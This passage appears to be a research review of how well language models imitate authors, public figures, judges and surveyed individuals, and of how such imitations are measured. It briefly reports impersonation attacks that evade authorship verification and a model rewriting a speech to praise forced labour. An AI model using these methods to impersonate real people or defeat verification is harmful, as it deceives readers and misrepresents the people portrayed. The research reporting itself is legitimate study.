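Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated LUAR on product reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers, measuring distance as 1 minus similarity. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same customer and 0.371 between two by different customers, and a cut-off of 0.265 separated the two groups best. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

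None of these programs checks a text's claims. Inserting "not" into the key sentences of a book review would reverse its verdict but barely change its style score. The programs are sensitive to subject matter, however, because each author tends to return to the same subjects, so a program can identify a mining correspondent by the topic.

### Five samples from an ordinary writer

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well language models imitate the writing of 400 people who were not famous, using news articles, emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit posts and blogs. They gave each of six models five samples of a person's writing and a neutral summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text. For comparison, they had four of the models work from the summary alone. They did no fine-tuning, arguing that most users have few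 samples and that a separate model for each user would cost too much.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better performers, got these results:

| Writing | Authors | Verified as the author's, with samples | Verified, without samples | Author in top five, with samples | Author in top five, without samples | Author in top five, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 97% | 94% | 92% | 88% | 95% |
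| Emails | 150 | 96% | 86% | 60% | 29% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 66% | 53% | 36% | 19% | 90% |
| Blogs | 100 | 21% | 10% | 44% | 20% | 96% |

The samples helped everywhere, but the news results show that some of these scores mean little. A model given no samples of the journalist's writing still passed verification 94% of the time. The verification program compared each imitation with the real article from which the summary came, so the two always shared a subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attribution also picks up topic, and suggest that the news scores are high because each journalist covers a distinct topic.

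Blogs and forums are harder to imitate, because people write there informally and in very different ways. Imitations of forum posts scored better with the verification program, and imitations of blogs scored better with the attribution program. Most imitations also failed the simpler test of seeming human. GPTZero, another detector, classified under 1% of GPT-4o's forum and blog imitations as human. Gemini's imitations did better, reaching 54% on emails, though Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the detector is better at catching GPT models.

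When the researchers went from two samples to ten, the imitations barely improved. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and found that performance peaked at five. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text made attribution worse, perhaps because a narrow selection shows less of a writer's range.

### Newer models

Gupta and Ishihara repeated this kind of test with models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles, which should have made imitation easier. Each model read three reviews by one person, then wrote a review in that person's style about a different kind of product. An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR distance from the real reviews was below the 0.265 cut-off.

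Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. Both GPT-5.2 models and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones it had just read. With a longer prompt that forbade copying, they still contained 690. Real reviewers repeated their own sentences 58 times between one half of their reviews and the other. In one case Gemini copied a reviewer's complaint, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", but replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

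In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the models fine-tuned on novelists' work wrote passages that shared little wording with the originals, so copying does not explain their success.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) helps explain why the other models failed. Sawant had Qwen 3 32B, a fairly small open model, imitate 50 bloggers using four kinds of prompt, which ranged from no information about the blogger to writing samples with explicit style statistics. On LUAR, two sets of posts by the same blogger had a similarity of 0.756, and sets by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so they resembled their targets less than another blogger's posts did. Yet LUAR could usually identify the target blogger by comparing an imitation with the model's other imitations. The prompts therefore did change the model's prose, but it kept a style of its own.

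Sawant also shows that a test can easily make an imitation look better than it is. When he opened the prompt with the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary, the share of imitations that a second model accepted as possibly by the same author rose from 22% to 50%, even though the imitating model had no other information about the blogger. He also had the second model list five traits of each blogger's style and check for them. Imitations written from a style profile showed 54% of the traits, while the blogger's own posts showed only 43%. A language model produced both the profile and the checklist by summarising the same blog, so the imitations were in effect written to match the checklist. Scores on this checklist had almost no correlation with LUAR.

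*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when prompted to rewrite a text in someone else's style and keep its meaning, did not evade verification. This result concerns simple prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks with open models succeeded in impersonation up to 78% of the time.

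### Scoring the wording and the verdict

All these experiments either fix the content in advance or ignore it. To find out whether judgment comes with the prose, a tester would have to score the same emulation on both. For example, they could train a model on a critic's essays, then compare its review of a new book with the critic's, scoring style and verdict separately. No published experiment appears to do this with a new book, and few do anything similar.

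In *TwinVoice*, a benchmark by Du and colleagues that covers both wording and substance, seven models did best on word choice and opinion, and worst on tone and on remembering facts about the person. These results don't show whether a reply with the right words also had the right opinion, because annotators assigned labels such as word choice and opinion to test items, and the benchmark averages over all items with a given label. For freely written replies, a GPT-5 judge gave a single mark from 1 to 5 for opinion, logic and style together, and the best model averaged 2.13. The paper's conclusion lists unstable opinions among the models' persistent failures, which fits poorly with opinion being one of their best results.

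DigiDan came closer, because experts on Dennett noticed answers that sounded like him but took positions he rejected. However, Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not score style and position separately.

Judicial opinions are useful for testing whether a model that imitates an author's prose also captures their judgment, because they contain long arguments that end in a verdict. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which Hamilton trained nine copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the opinions of one US Supreme Court justice. Each copy then predicted how its justice would vote. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) adds that the copies did better than chance on cases from 2010 to 2016 but did not match the best existing methods. For comparison, *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*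 (2014) describes a purely statistical model built on a database of past cases and votes. It correctly forecast 70.9% of individual votes over sixty years without imitating anyone's prose.

In a newer experiment, reported in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), language models read the past opinions of eleven justices and placed each opinion on 14 scales. One scale runs from natural law, the view that law rests partly on morality, to legal positivism, which denies this. Each justice's average positions form a profile of 14 numbers, without the justice's name or any of their sentences. Ten recent models then received a profile, the facts of a case and its central yes-or-no question, and predicted the justice's answer.

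The test used 110 cases, and for each the models had to predict both the author of the majority opinion and the author of the dissent. A model without a profile gives the same answer for both, so it scores exactly 50%. With profiles, the models averaged 61.7%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%.

The models were much more accurate on majority opinions than on dissents, a difference the average doesn't show. Without profiles, they sided with the majority 91% of the time, so they were right about only 9% of dissenters. Profiles raised this to 41% but also led to some mistakes about majority authors. The models still assigned the majority's answer to most dissenters, and a justice's own judgment shows most clearly in a dissent.

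Zheng and colleagues attribute correct predictions to reasoning about the profile because the prompt leaves out the justice's name. This is a little too confident. The prompt includes the facts of the case, so a model may recognise a famous case, remember its outcome, and guess from the profile which justice is involved. Some of the gain could come from this leakage.

### Phrases and habits of thought

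The best reason to expect a model that imitates an author's prose to pick up the author's judgment is that many habitual phrases are also habitual steps in an argument. A judge who keeps writing that a law must have the ordinary meaning it had when Congress passed it is describing a method for deciding cases. A philosopher who often writes "it does not follow that" habitually looks for gaps between premises and conclusions. To predict when such a phrase comes next, a model has to learn what prompts the writer to use it. Fine-tuning on a lifetime of an author's arguments would therefore teach some of the reasoning as well as the style.

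Hamilton's result gives this argument some support, because his models learned from the justices' writing and predicted their votes better than chance. But a model can do that by learning roughly how conservative a justice is, without learning how the justice reasons.

Other results count against the argument. Gemini's copied sentences included "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", which attributed to the reviewer a favourable opinion of something they had never reviewed. If the reviewer likes almost everything, this guess will usually be right, but it will be wrong about a product that would have disappointed them, which is when a reader most needs their judgment.

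Models also seem able to emulate a person's judgment without the person's phrases. Zheng and colleagues described each justice with 14 numbers and no wording, and these profiles still improved the predictions. Park and colleagues' emulations of interviewed Americans lost little accuracy when summaries replaced the interviewees' own words. Wording may still help. A justice's full opinions might have improved the predictions more than the 14 numbers did, but Zheng and colleagues did not compare the two.

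Even when a phrase names a method, the method may not determine the result. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on the ordinary public meaning of the law when Congress passed it. Justices Alito and Kavanaugh dissented, and each also appealed to the words' ordinary meaning. A model could learn from any of the three when to invoke ordinary meaning and still be unable to predict how that justice would vote.

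## Famous people imitated from what a model already knows

Zheng and colleagues kept the justices' names out of their prompts so that the models would have to work from the profiles. To imitate someone famous, a builder can instead supply little more than the name and rely on what the model learned about that person in pretraining. This requires no archive, further training or consent, so anyone can do it with any politician, judge or historical figure.

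### What a name brings up

Pretraining text contains a famous person's speeches and interviews, and usually far more text that other people wrote about them. Training on sentences about Margaret Thatcher makes words like "privatisation" more likely near her name, whether the sentence came from her, an admirer or an opponent. The model learns some of the person's views and some of their reputation, without labels that distinguish the two.

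Fame matters because a model best remembers what appears often in its training text. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) gives judges and lawyers as examples of people who appear too rarely online for training text to cover them well. Even elected politicians can be obscure to a model. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3 only the names of the Parliament's members and asked it to reason about how each would vote. Its reasoning mentioned the correct political group at least once for only 150 of 653 members. The model may have known the group of more members than that, since it could know a group without mentioning it.

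Language probably contributed, since newspapers cover a Latvian member's career mostly in Latvian, and models see far less Latvian than English. People who lived before the web are well covered only if later writers kept discussing them, and sometimes only in translation, so a model's Socrates is likely to sound like Plato's translators. Text from every decade of a long career also blends together, as it did when DigiDan gave Dennett's older view of robots.

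When little has been written about a person, the model can rely on what is typical of similar people. Its version of a little-known Conservative MP will then be a generic Conservative MP, which may be enough to convince a television audience.

### Answers in the names of Question Time panellists

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, used 30 episodes of *Question Time* from 2020 and 2021. On this BBC programme, a panel answers questions from the audience. Half of the panellists were politicians, and most of the others were business people, journalists, medical experts and writers. GPT-4 Turbo impersonated each panellist and answered the same questions in about 200 words. Its prompt included the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, so it was not relying on pretraining alone, but that paragraph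 says little beyond the person's background, party and offices.

A representative sample of 948 British adults rated 520 real answers and their machine-generated counterparts on five-point scales. For authenticity, they rated how likely each answer was to have come from the person it was attributed to. The researchers told participants only that the answers came from the programme, and revealed at the end that some were machine-generated.

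The table shows how far the model's answers outscored the real ones, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| One answer with a short biography | 0.28 | not rated | not rated |

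If the ratings were normally distributed, a difference of 0.66 would mean that a randomly chosen machine answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen real one about two-thirds of the time.

Because the real answer is authentic by definition, an imitation that scores higher has matched the audience's idea of the speaker, or of a good answer, better than the speaker did. The panellists spoke live on television, while the model wrote tidy prose that stuck to the question. Its answers reused far more of the question's words and almost never contained phrases like "I think". A few participants noted that the panellists had no time to prepare.

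Participants did pay some attention to who was speaking. When the researchers attributed a real answer to a randomly chosen panellist, participants rated it 0.46 standard deviations less authentic. But this shows only that they could tell when an answer didn't fit a biography, and an answer can fit a biography without being the person's own.

In the side-by-side comparison, participants judged about half of the machine's answers to differ in content from the person's own, and only about a third to be similar. How similar they rated an answer had almost no relation to how authentic they rated it. The judges were therefore not people who had watched the real politician take a particular position, and an invented position could pass as easily as the true one. Ratings looked much the same among participants who knew the speakers well, though there were too few of them for the differences to be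 statistically significant.

### Questions from the bench

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on speakers with far better documented habits. It had them play named Supreme Court justices questioning lawyers in 62 cases that the Court heard in the first half of 2024. The models received the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and wrote the next remark for the justice who had actually spoken at that point. Human annotators compared pairs of real and simulated remarks and picked the more realistic one.

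The real remarks won 41% of their comparisons, counting ties as half. Four of the eight simulators did better, led by a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could search the case files, at 56%. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outdid the justices. They had told the models to probe the lawyer's argument, whereas a real justice sometimes only remarks on procedure, and annotators may have preferred the more interesting question. None of the annotators had argued before an appellate court.

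The justices also joked and talked to one another, which the simulators hardly ever did. Adding a description of the justice's judicial philosophy and politics to the prompt did not noticeably change how combative the questions were. Either the name had already supplied that information, or the models made little use of it. The simulations did reflect some individual differences. GPT-4o wrote more neutral questions for Chief Justice Roberts than for Justice Alito, in line with earlier research on the two men.

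### Votes on the record

Recorded votes test substance better than ratings do, because each prediction can be checked against the actual vote. Kreutner and colleagues had models predict 27,770 votes by 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. The models learned about each proposal from the speeches of the political groups' representatives, with names and parties removed.

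About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always answered "for" would be right 77% of the time. To discourage this, the researchers used the weighted F1 score. For each type of vote,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of predictions of that type that were correct and R is the share of real votes of that type that the model caught. The final score averages the three types (for, against and abstain), weighted by how common each is. Always answering "for" gives P = 0.77 and R = 1, hence an F1 of 0.87 for that type and zero for the others, or about 0.67 overall.

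| Information about the member | Model | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, always "for" | none | 0.666 |
| Name | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.681 |
| Name and national party | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.722 |
| Name, party, group, country, age, gender and birthplace | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.728 |
| Same as above | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.793 |

The name alone raised the score by 0.015. Adding the national party brought the small model almost level with its score on the full description, so party accounted for most of the improvement. Kreutner and colleagues did not score the simple rule of voting with one's party, which would be the right comparison for an emulation of an individual. Their simulated members broke ranks nearly as often as the real ones, but they may not have been the same members. For the centre-left and liberal groups, whose positions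 the model usually got right, most of its mistakes were on members who had voted against their group.

In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) simulated 432 members of the US House of Representatives with GPT-4o mini. The prompt contained each member's party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. Simulated party leaders voted first so that other members could follow them. The system correctly predicted 91.8% of votes, compared with 86.5% for the best of five trained statistical models on the same data split.

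Li and colleagues also tested whether the model was drawing on its memory of the members. Accuracy fell only to 90.8% when they replaced names and bill numbers with random numbers, and to 90.1% when they swapped names between members with different views. Removing the members' basic information, including party, lowered accuracy by nearly nine points. They too report no party-line baseline, which would have been hard to beat in a House this partisan.

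The usual baseline for predicting Supreme Court decisions is that the petitioner, the side that lost in the lower court and appealed, always wins. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) puts the Court's reversal rate at a fairly steady 60%. *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023) combined the GPT-2 models trained on individual justices' opinions into a simulated court that ruled by majority vote, and it decided 60% of 96 test cases correctly. The individual models averaged about 57%, from 50% for Justice Scalia to 65% for Justice Alito. After correction for chance agreement, the simulated court was still slightly better than guessing. The models also wrote opinions, which cited precedents that did not exist. Hamilton took this as a hint that the Court's real decisions may not rest on coherent legal reasons. A simpler explanation is that the models guessed votes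 from the topic and the justice's leanings, and that the legal arguments they wrote did not affect those votes.

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) fine-tuned a model on fifteen years of decisions, filings and oral arguments. The model was built to forecast votes rather than to speak as a justice, but it shows how much a model can learn from the record.

| Method | Cases | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
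| Petitioner always wins | typical term | about 60% |
| Hamilton, one GPT-2 model per justice | 96 cases, 2010 to 2016 | about 57% |
| *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court*, one statistical model per justice | 1998 to 2015 terms | 73% |
| Stiglitz, one fine-tuned model | 2024 term | 74% |
| Human forecasters, pooled | 2024 term | 80% |

The rows cover different cases, so small differences between them mean little. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted the winner in 82% of cases, compared with 76% for the human forecasters, though a single term is a small sample.

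General-purpose chatbots can now attempt the same task without special training. The founder of FantasySCOTUS, a Supreme Court prediction league, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that asking an AI agent now gives far more accurate forecasts than his older algorithm, though he gave no figures. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predict every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

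### Remembering the answer

Leakage is a particular risk with famous people, because their words and votes are public. If a model remembers a share c of the test answers and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

score = c + (1 − c)a

For example, a model that scores 80% and has memorized 30% of the answers is right on only 71% of the remaining questions, since (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 0.71. The tester knows the score but usually can't measure the share of answers the model has memorized.

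The remedy is to test the model on events after its cut-off date, when its training data ends. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its stated cut-off came before the first vote in their set. They note that they had to rely on the developer's statement of that date, and that the model may have seen votes on similar earlier proposals. All four models that Stillwell and Harrington used were released before the start of the term whose rulings they predicted, so the models could not have learned those rulings in pretraining.

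A model that can search the web can look up a ruling, so its predictions also need to be recorded before the decision. For this reason, National Law Review published three AI platforms' predictions in *Chatrie*, a case about police access to phone location data, while the Court was still considering it. Two predicted a 5–4 reversal and the third a 7–2 reversal.

A late date isn't always enough, however, because politicians repeat themselves. A senator's answer in an interview last week may be the one she has given for twenty years, and a model that gets it right may be recalling an earlier answer. New questions, like those Dennett answered, are a safer test, but few politicians will answer a set of them for researchers.

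GPT-4 Turbo's training data could have included transcripts of the *Question Time* broadcasts, which took place before OpenAI trained the model. But half of its answers differed from the real ones, so it wasn't just reproducing the transcripts.

### Historical figures

Dead people make no new statements, so researchers can't use the cut-off test unless someone finds a lost letter. Instead, they look for errors, mainly references to things the person could not have known.

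*Character-LLM* (2023) was an early attempt to prevent these errors by fine-tuning. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on scenes reconstructed from a figure's life. They added "protective experiences", in which the character is confused by a modern subject, such as a request to write computer code, to teach the model not to show knowledge the character would lack. They found that the trained models remembered experiences and kept the characters' personalities, but the models' wider knowledge still led them to invent memories.

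*TimeChara* (2024) focuses on what a character knows at a particular moment. Its main example is a fifth-year Harry Potter who mentions his future wife, but imitations of real people raise the same problem, as when DigiDan described an old book of Dennett's as forthcoming. An imitation of Churchill in 1935 should show no knowledge of Dunkirk, but nearly everything written about him since 1940 was written by people who knew what happened there.

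Avoiding an anachronism takes more than remembering dates. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes a test that asks whether one US president could have met another, or used a certain invention in office. The model has to recall two time spans and check that they overlap:

latest start ≤ earliest end

Lincoln died in 1865 and Bell patented the telephone in 1876, so a model imitating Lincoln fails a check for anachronisms if it has him telephone his generals. The model could make this mistake and still list the presidents in the right order.

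*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) distinguishes this from a second kind of mistake. Socrates should be puzzled by a question about the Python programming language, while Martin Luther King should correct someone who calls him a physicist. Models often refuse to answer the first kind of question, whereas an ancient Greek would ask what the unfamiliar term meant.

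Invented facts are harder to catch when they fit the period. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) describes a simulation of the late Iron Age in which a character brought up the Atuatuci, a real tribe known from Caesar's writings, though its instructions did not mention them. The paper accepts this as plausible embellishment but not as evidence about the past. It recommends that historians and archaeologists check such details, but a student chatting with a simulated Caesar would have no expert to do this.

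All these tests concern knowledge, so they would not detect an emulation that gives a historical figure modern opinions. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. An emulation of him that condemned slavery could get every date right and never mention a later invention, but it would still misrepresent him on an important subject.

### What safety training does to a portrayal

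The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant also teaches it to avoid harmful text, which could make it refuse to play someone or play them as milder than they are. Refusals hardly appear in these studies. Herbold and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's answers for refusals on ethical grounds and found none. Kreutner and colleagues had Llama 3 write speeches arguing the opposite of real ones, and they warn that it can turn a speech for banning products of forced labour into one praising forced labour as economically responsible.

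The evidence for softening is less clear. Without a persona, the larger Llama 3 voted for all but four of the 47 proposals. With personas, the models were most accurate for centre-left and liberal groups and least accurate for groups at both ends of the political spectrum. When the researchers replaced the speeches with reversed versions, simulated members of the outer groups changed their votes much more often than those of the centre. Kreutner and colleagues interpret this as a centre-left bias, and cite earlier research finding that training on human feedback increases such a bias. But the models also predicted the far left badly, so a general tendency to agree explains the results at least as well. The speeches may have encouraged that tendency, since two-thirds of them supported the proposals.

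Zhang and colleagues tested whether simulated justices would object when provoked. They rewrote the lawyer's last remark so that it broke courtroom decorum, pushed a political view the justice was known to oppose, or abandoned the lawyer's own side. A real justice would be expected to object. The best simulators objected to under 40% of the breaches of decorum and under 10% of the other two provocations.

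Zhang and colleagues suggest that too much training towards agreeableness may be the cause, but their simulated questions were more combative overall than the real ones. A model that presses every legal point and ignores an insult may instead be following its instruction to question the argument. Neither group compared the same model in the same role before and after safety training, which would help settle the question.

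## Digital twins tested on 164 new outcomes

A private citizen has no speeches or recorded votes for a model to draw on, so a digital twin of that person depends on the information its builder collects. In early 2025, a group based at Columbia University collected and released 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions each, as described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The twins built from these answers did well in their first test and were tested on a much harder one a few months later.

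### The Twin-2K-500 panel

The participants came from Prolific, which matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each spent almost two and a half hours on the questions over four sessions. They answered 14 demographic questions, filled in 19 personality tests, and took tests of reasoning, vocabulary and financial knowledge. They also chose how to divide sums of money, took part in 16 well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and decided whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price.

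Toubia and colleagues left the experiments and the product choices, 88 questions in all, out of the twins' prompts and included everything else. In the fourth session, two weeks after inviting people to the third, they asked the 88 questions again to measure how consistently people answered them. Their scoring gave partial credit for near misses.

The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, had an accuracy of 71.7%. The participants' own answers from the two sessions agreed with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins' normalised accuracy was about 88%. Random answers scored 59.2%, a normalised accuracy of 72%, so the 88% is easy to overinterpret. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random answers and the participants' own consistency. The test didn't compare the twins with a demographic or generic simulation, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement over random answers came from the personal records.

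More than a dozen variations on the method, including other models, shorter summaries and a version fine-tuned on 500 participants, scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

The twins reproduced the average human result in only about half of the experiments. One experiment asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Another experiment tested whether an arbitrary high or low number pulls people's estimates towards it. It did for people who had to guess how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

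All 16 experiments came from published research, so they could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. A fairer test needed questions that the panel had not yet answered and that were less likely to be in that data.

### Nineteen new studies

Start-ups already sell simulations of this kind. One of them, Simile, grew out of Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans and recently raised $100 million. Peng and colleagues, a team of 23 that included the panel's creators, thought the evidence was too thin to support such products. Between April and June 2025 they invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The team then gave each person's twin the same survey and assigned it to the same experimental condition.

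Members of the team designed the studies in their own areas of research, which included privacy, hiring algorithms, political donations, creativity and luxury goods. One study measured how likely people were to share headlines such as "Spotify Launches Playlists For Dogs Left Home Alone". Another tested whether they would rather live in a sparse apartment or a cluttered one. The participants saw photographs of the apartments, and the twins read descriptions of them.

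The team preregistered the studies, publicly recording in advance the 164 outcomes they would measure and how they would score them. They made no prediction about how well the twins would do. The main results come from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
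| None, generic simulation | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond to surveys. Using the full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 over the generic simulation, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Its 0.002 advantage over demographic simulation was too small to distinguish from chance.

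The record helped more with correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes but averaged only 0.197, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers to a typical question. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence. The generic simulation's correlation is above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, which made its answers vary too.

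People's inconsistent answers can't explain a result this low. The study reports no general test-retest reliability for the new outcomes, so the exact maximum correlation is unknown. But even if that reliability were only 0.5, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.71.

The twins were not much better at estimating the group's average answer. Their averages differed from the real ones by 0.35 standard deviations, and the team calculates that asking ten randomly chosen people would give about the same error. Adding more twins would not help, because they tend to err in the same direction.

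### Models, settings and subjects

Changing the set-up made little difference. The best results came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1. The newest of these models dates from late 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how 2026 models would perform.

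A summary of about 13,000 characters, with test scores instead of individual answers, worked about as well as the full 128,000-character record. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers brought no significant gain and made the model worse at following formatting instructions. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers had fine-tuned on ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. It was more accurate than the original Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. The team suggests that the prompt format may have put Centaur at a disadvantage, because it was trained on single questions and the new surveys presented many at once.

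The choice of question mattered far more than the choice of model. In one study, participants rated how strongly they felt a lack of control over their lives. The twins' ratings had a correlation of 0.555 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.105 for demographic simulation. The twins' records contained tests of anxiety, depression and neuroticism, which probably helped.

Across all the outcomes, the correlation tended to be higher for questions about reasoning, personality, conflict and how people deal with technology. It was lower for questions about politics, judgments of whether something is good or bad, and questions with a socially desirable answer, such as whether one would become an organ donor. The twins seemed to give the socially desirable answer more often than people did. Peng and colleagues trace such errors to five recurring distortions, one of which is that twins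 tend to resemble one another too closely.

### Classic experiments and unfamiliar ones

The study's best-known evidence of leakage comes from two experiments on default effects, the tendency of people to stick with whatever option they already have. In a classic 2003 experiment, people were more likely to be organ donors if they had to opt out than if they had to opt in. Peng and colleagues repeated it word for word with 600 participants and their twins. They also ran an experiment in which the default was either a green energy supplier or a cheaper conventional one.

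| | Organ donation, original wording | Green energy, altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | No significant default effect | Strong default effect |
| Twins | Strong default effect | No significant default effect |

The twins got both experiments wrong. When donation was the default, 88% of the twins remained donors, compared with 61% of the participants. The team thinks the twins were probably following the published result, which had appeared often in the model's training text, and that the green energy version had appeared there less often.

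That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it. The green energy scenario wasn't really new, because the team took it from a 2008 study and changed only the company names. The two experiments also concern different subjects, and the model may lean more strongly toward one answer on organ donation. A cleaner test would give twins the same experiment in its original wording and in a disguised version.

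Two other studies make the explanation more plausible. Earlier research had found that people become choosier about the news they share after a prompt to think about accuracy. With a new set of entertaining headlines, the prompts had no detectable effect on the 1,003 participants, but the twins became choosier, as the earlier research predicts. The model could not have memorized answers about these headlines, but its training could have included the general finding. The question about accuracy may also have cued the twins to be choosier.

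The other study tested the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior version of one product makes people more likely to choose the better version. The team used newly written descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans, and found the effect in people but not in their twins.

Matching an average effect is also different from predicting individual choices. The twins predicted people's choices correctly 69% of the time on green energy, where they missed the average effect, and 58% on organ donation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on each.

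It seems difficult for people using twins to correct for errors of this kind with their own judgment. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The real effect among human participants fell within the margin of error of the group's predictions all five times, but the effect among twins did so only twice.

### Why a study built on interviews reached a kinder verdict

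Park and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in their interview study of 1,052 Americans, whose emulations drew on a two-hour interview, answers to survey questions, or both. They tested the emulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes to subjects such as religion, family and government. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

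| Method | Exact matches on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.0% |
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and survey answers together closed 65% of the gap between demographic simulation and the participants' own consistency. In the Columbia study, the full record hardly improved on demographic simulation. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

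One difference is the type of correlation, but it doesn't explain the gap. Park and colleagues mainly correlate across each person's questions, but they also report correlations across people, and that figure is 0.64 for questions with ordered options. Their method estimates the correlation between people's underlying opinions rather than the options they ticked, which usually gives a higher number. Even so, the emulations came fairly close to the participants' own retest correlation of 0.76.

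The scoring of accuracy also differs. The General Social Survey scores count only exact matches, while the Columbia formula is more lenient, which leaves less room for a personal record to make a difference. Anyone could rescore the public Columbia data by exact match, but Peng and colleagues do not report doing so. Lenient scoring doesn't explain the low correlations.

The choice of model probably explains only a small part of the difference. Newer models did not significantly change the Columbia results. In the interview study, Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than Opus 5.5, matched 69.0% of answers when it had both the interview and the survey answers, still well above what Opus 5.5 achieved with demographics alone.

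A person's account of their upbringing, church and politics helps a lot in predicting their answers to a survey on religion and government, but less in predicting whether they would pay more for a sweater with a digital certificate. Peng and colleagues complained that nobody could tell how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since removed test questions that substantially overlapped with the interview or with other survey questions, and the emulations still did well. Near-duplicates are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for their success, but the test still includes questions on related subjects.

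Participants in the interview study also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.27 for demographic simulation, 0.29 for emulations with the interview and survey answers, and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. When the test moved from attitudes to behaviour, the two-hour interview did not improve accuracy, much as 500 answers had barely improved it in the Columbia study.

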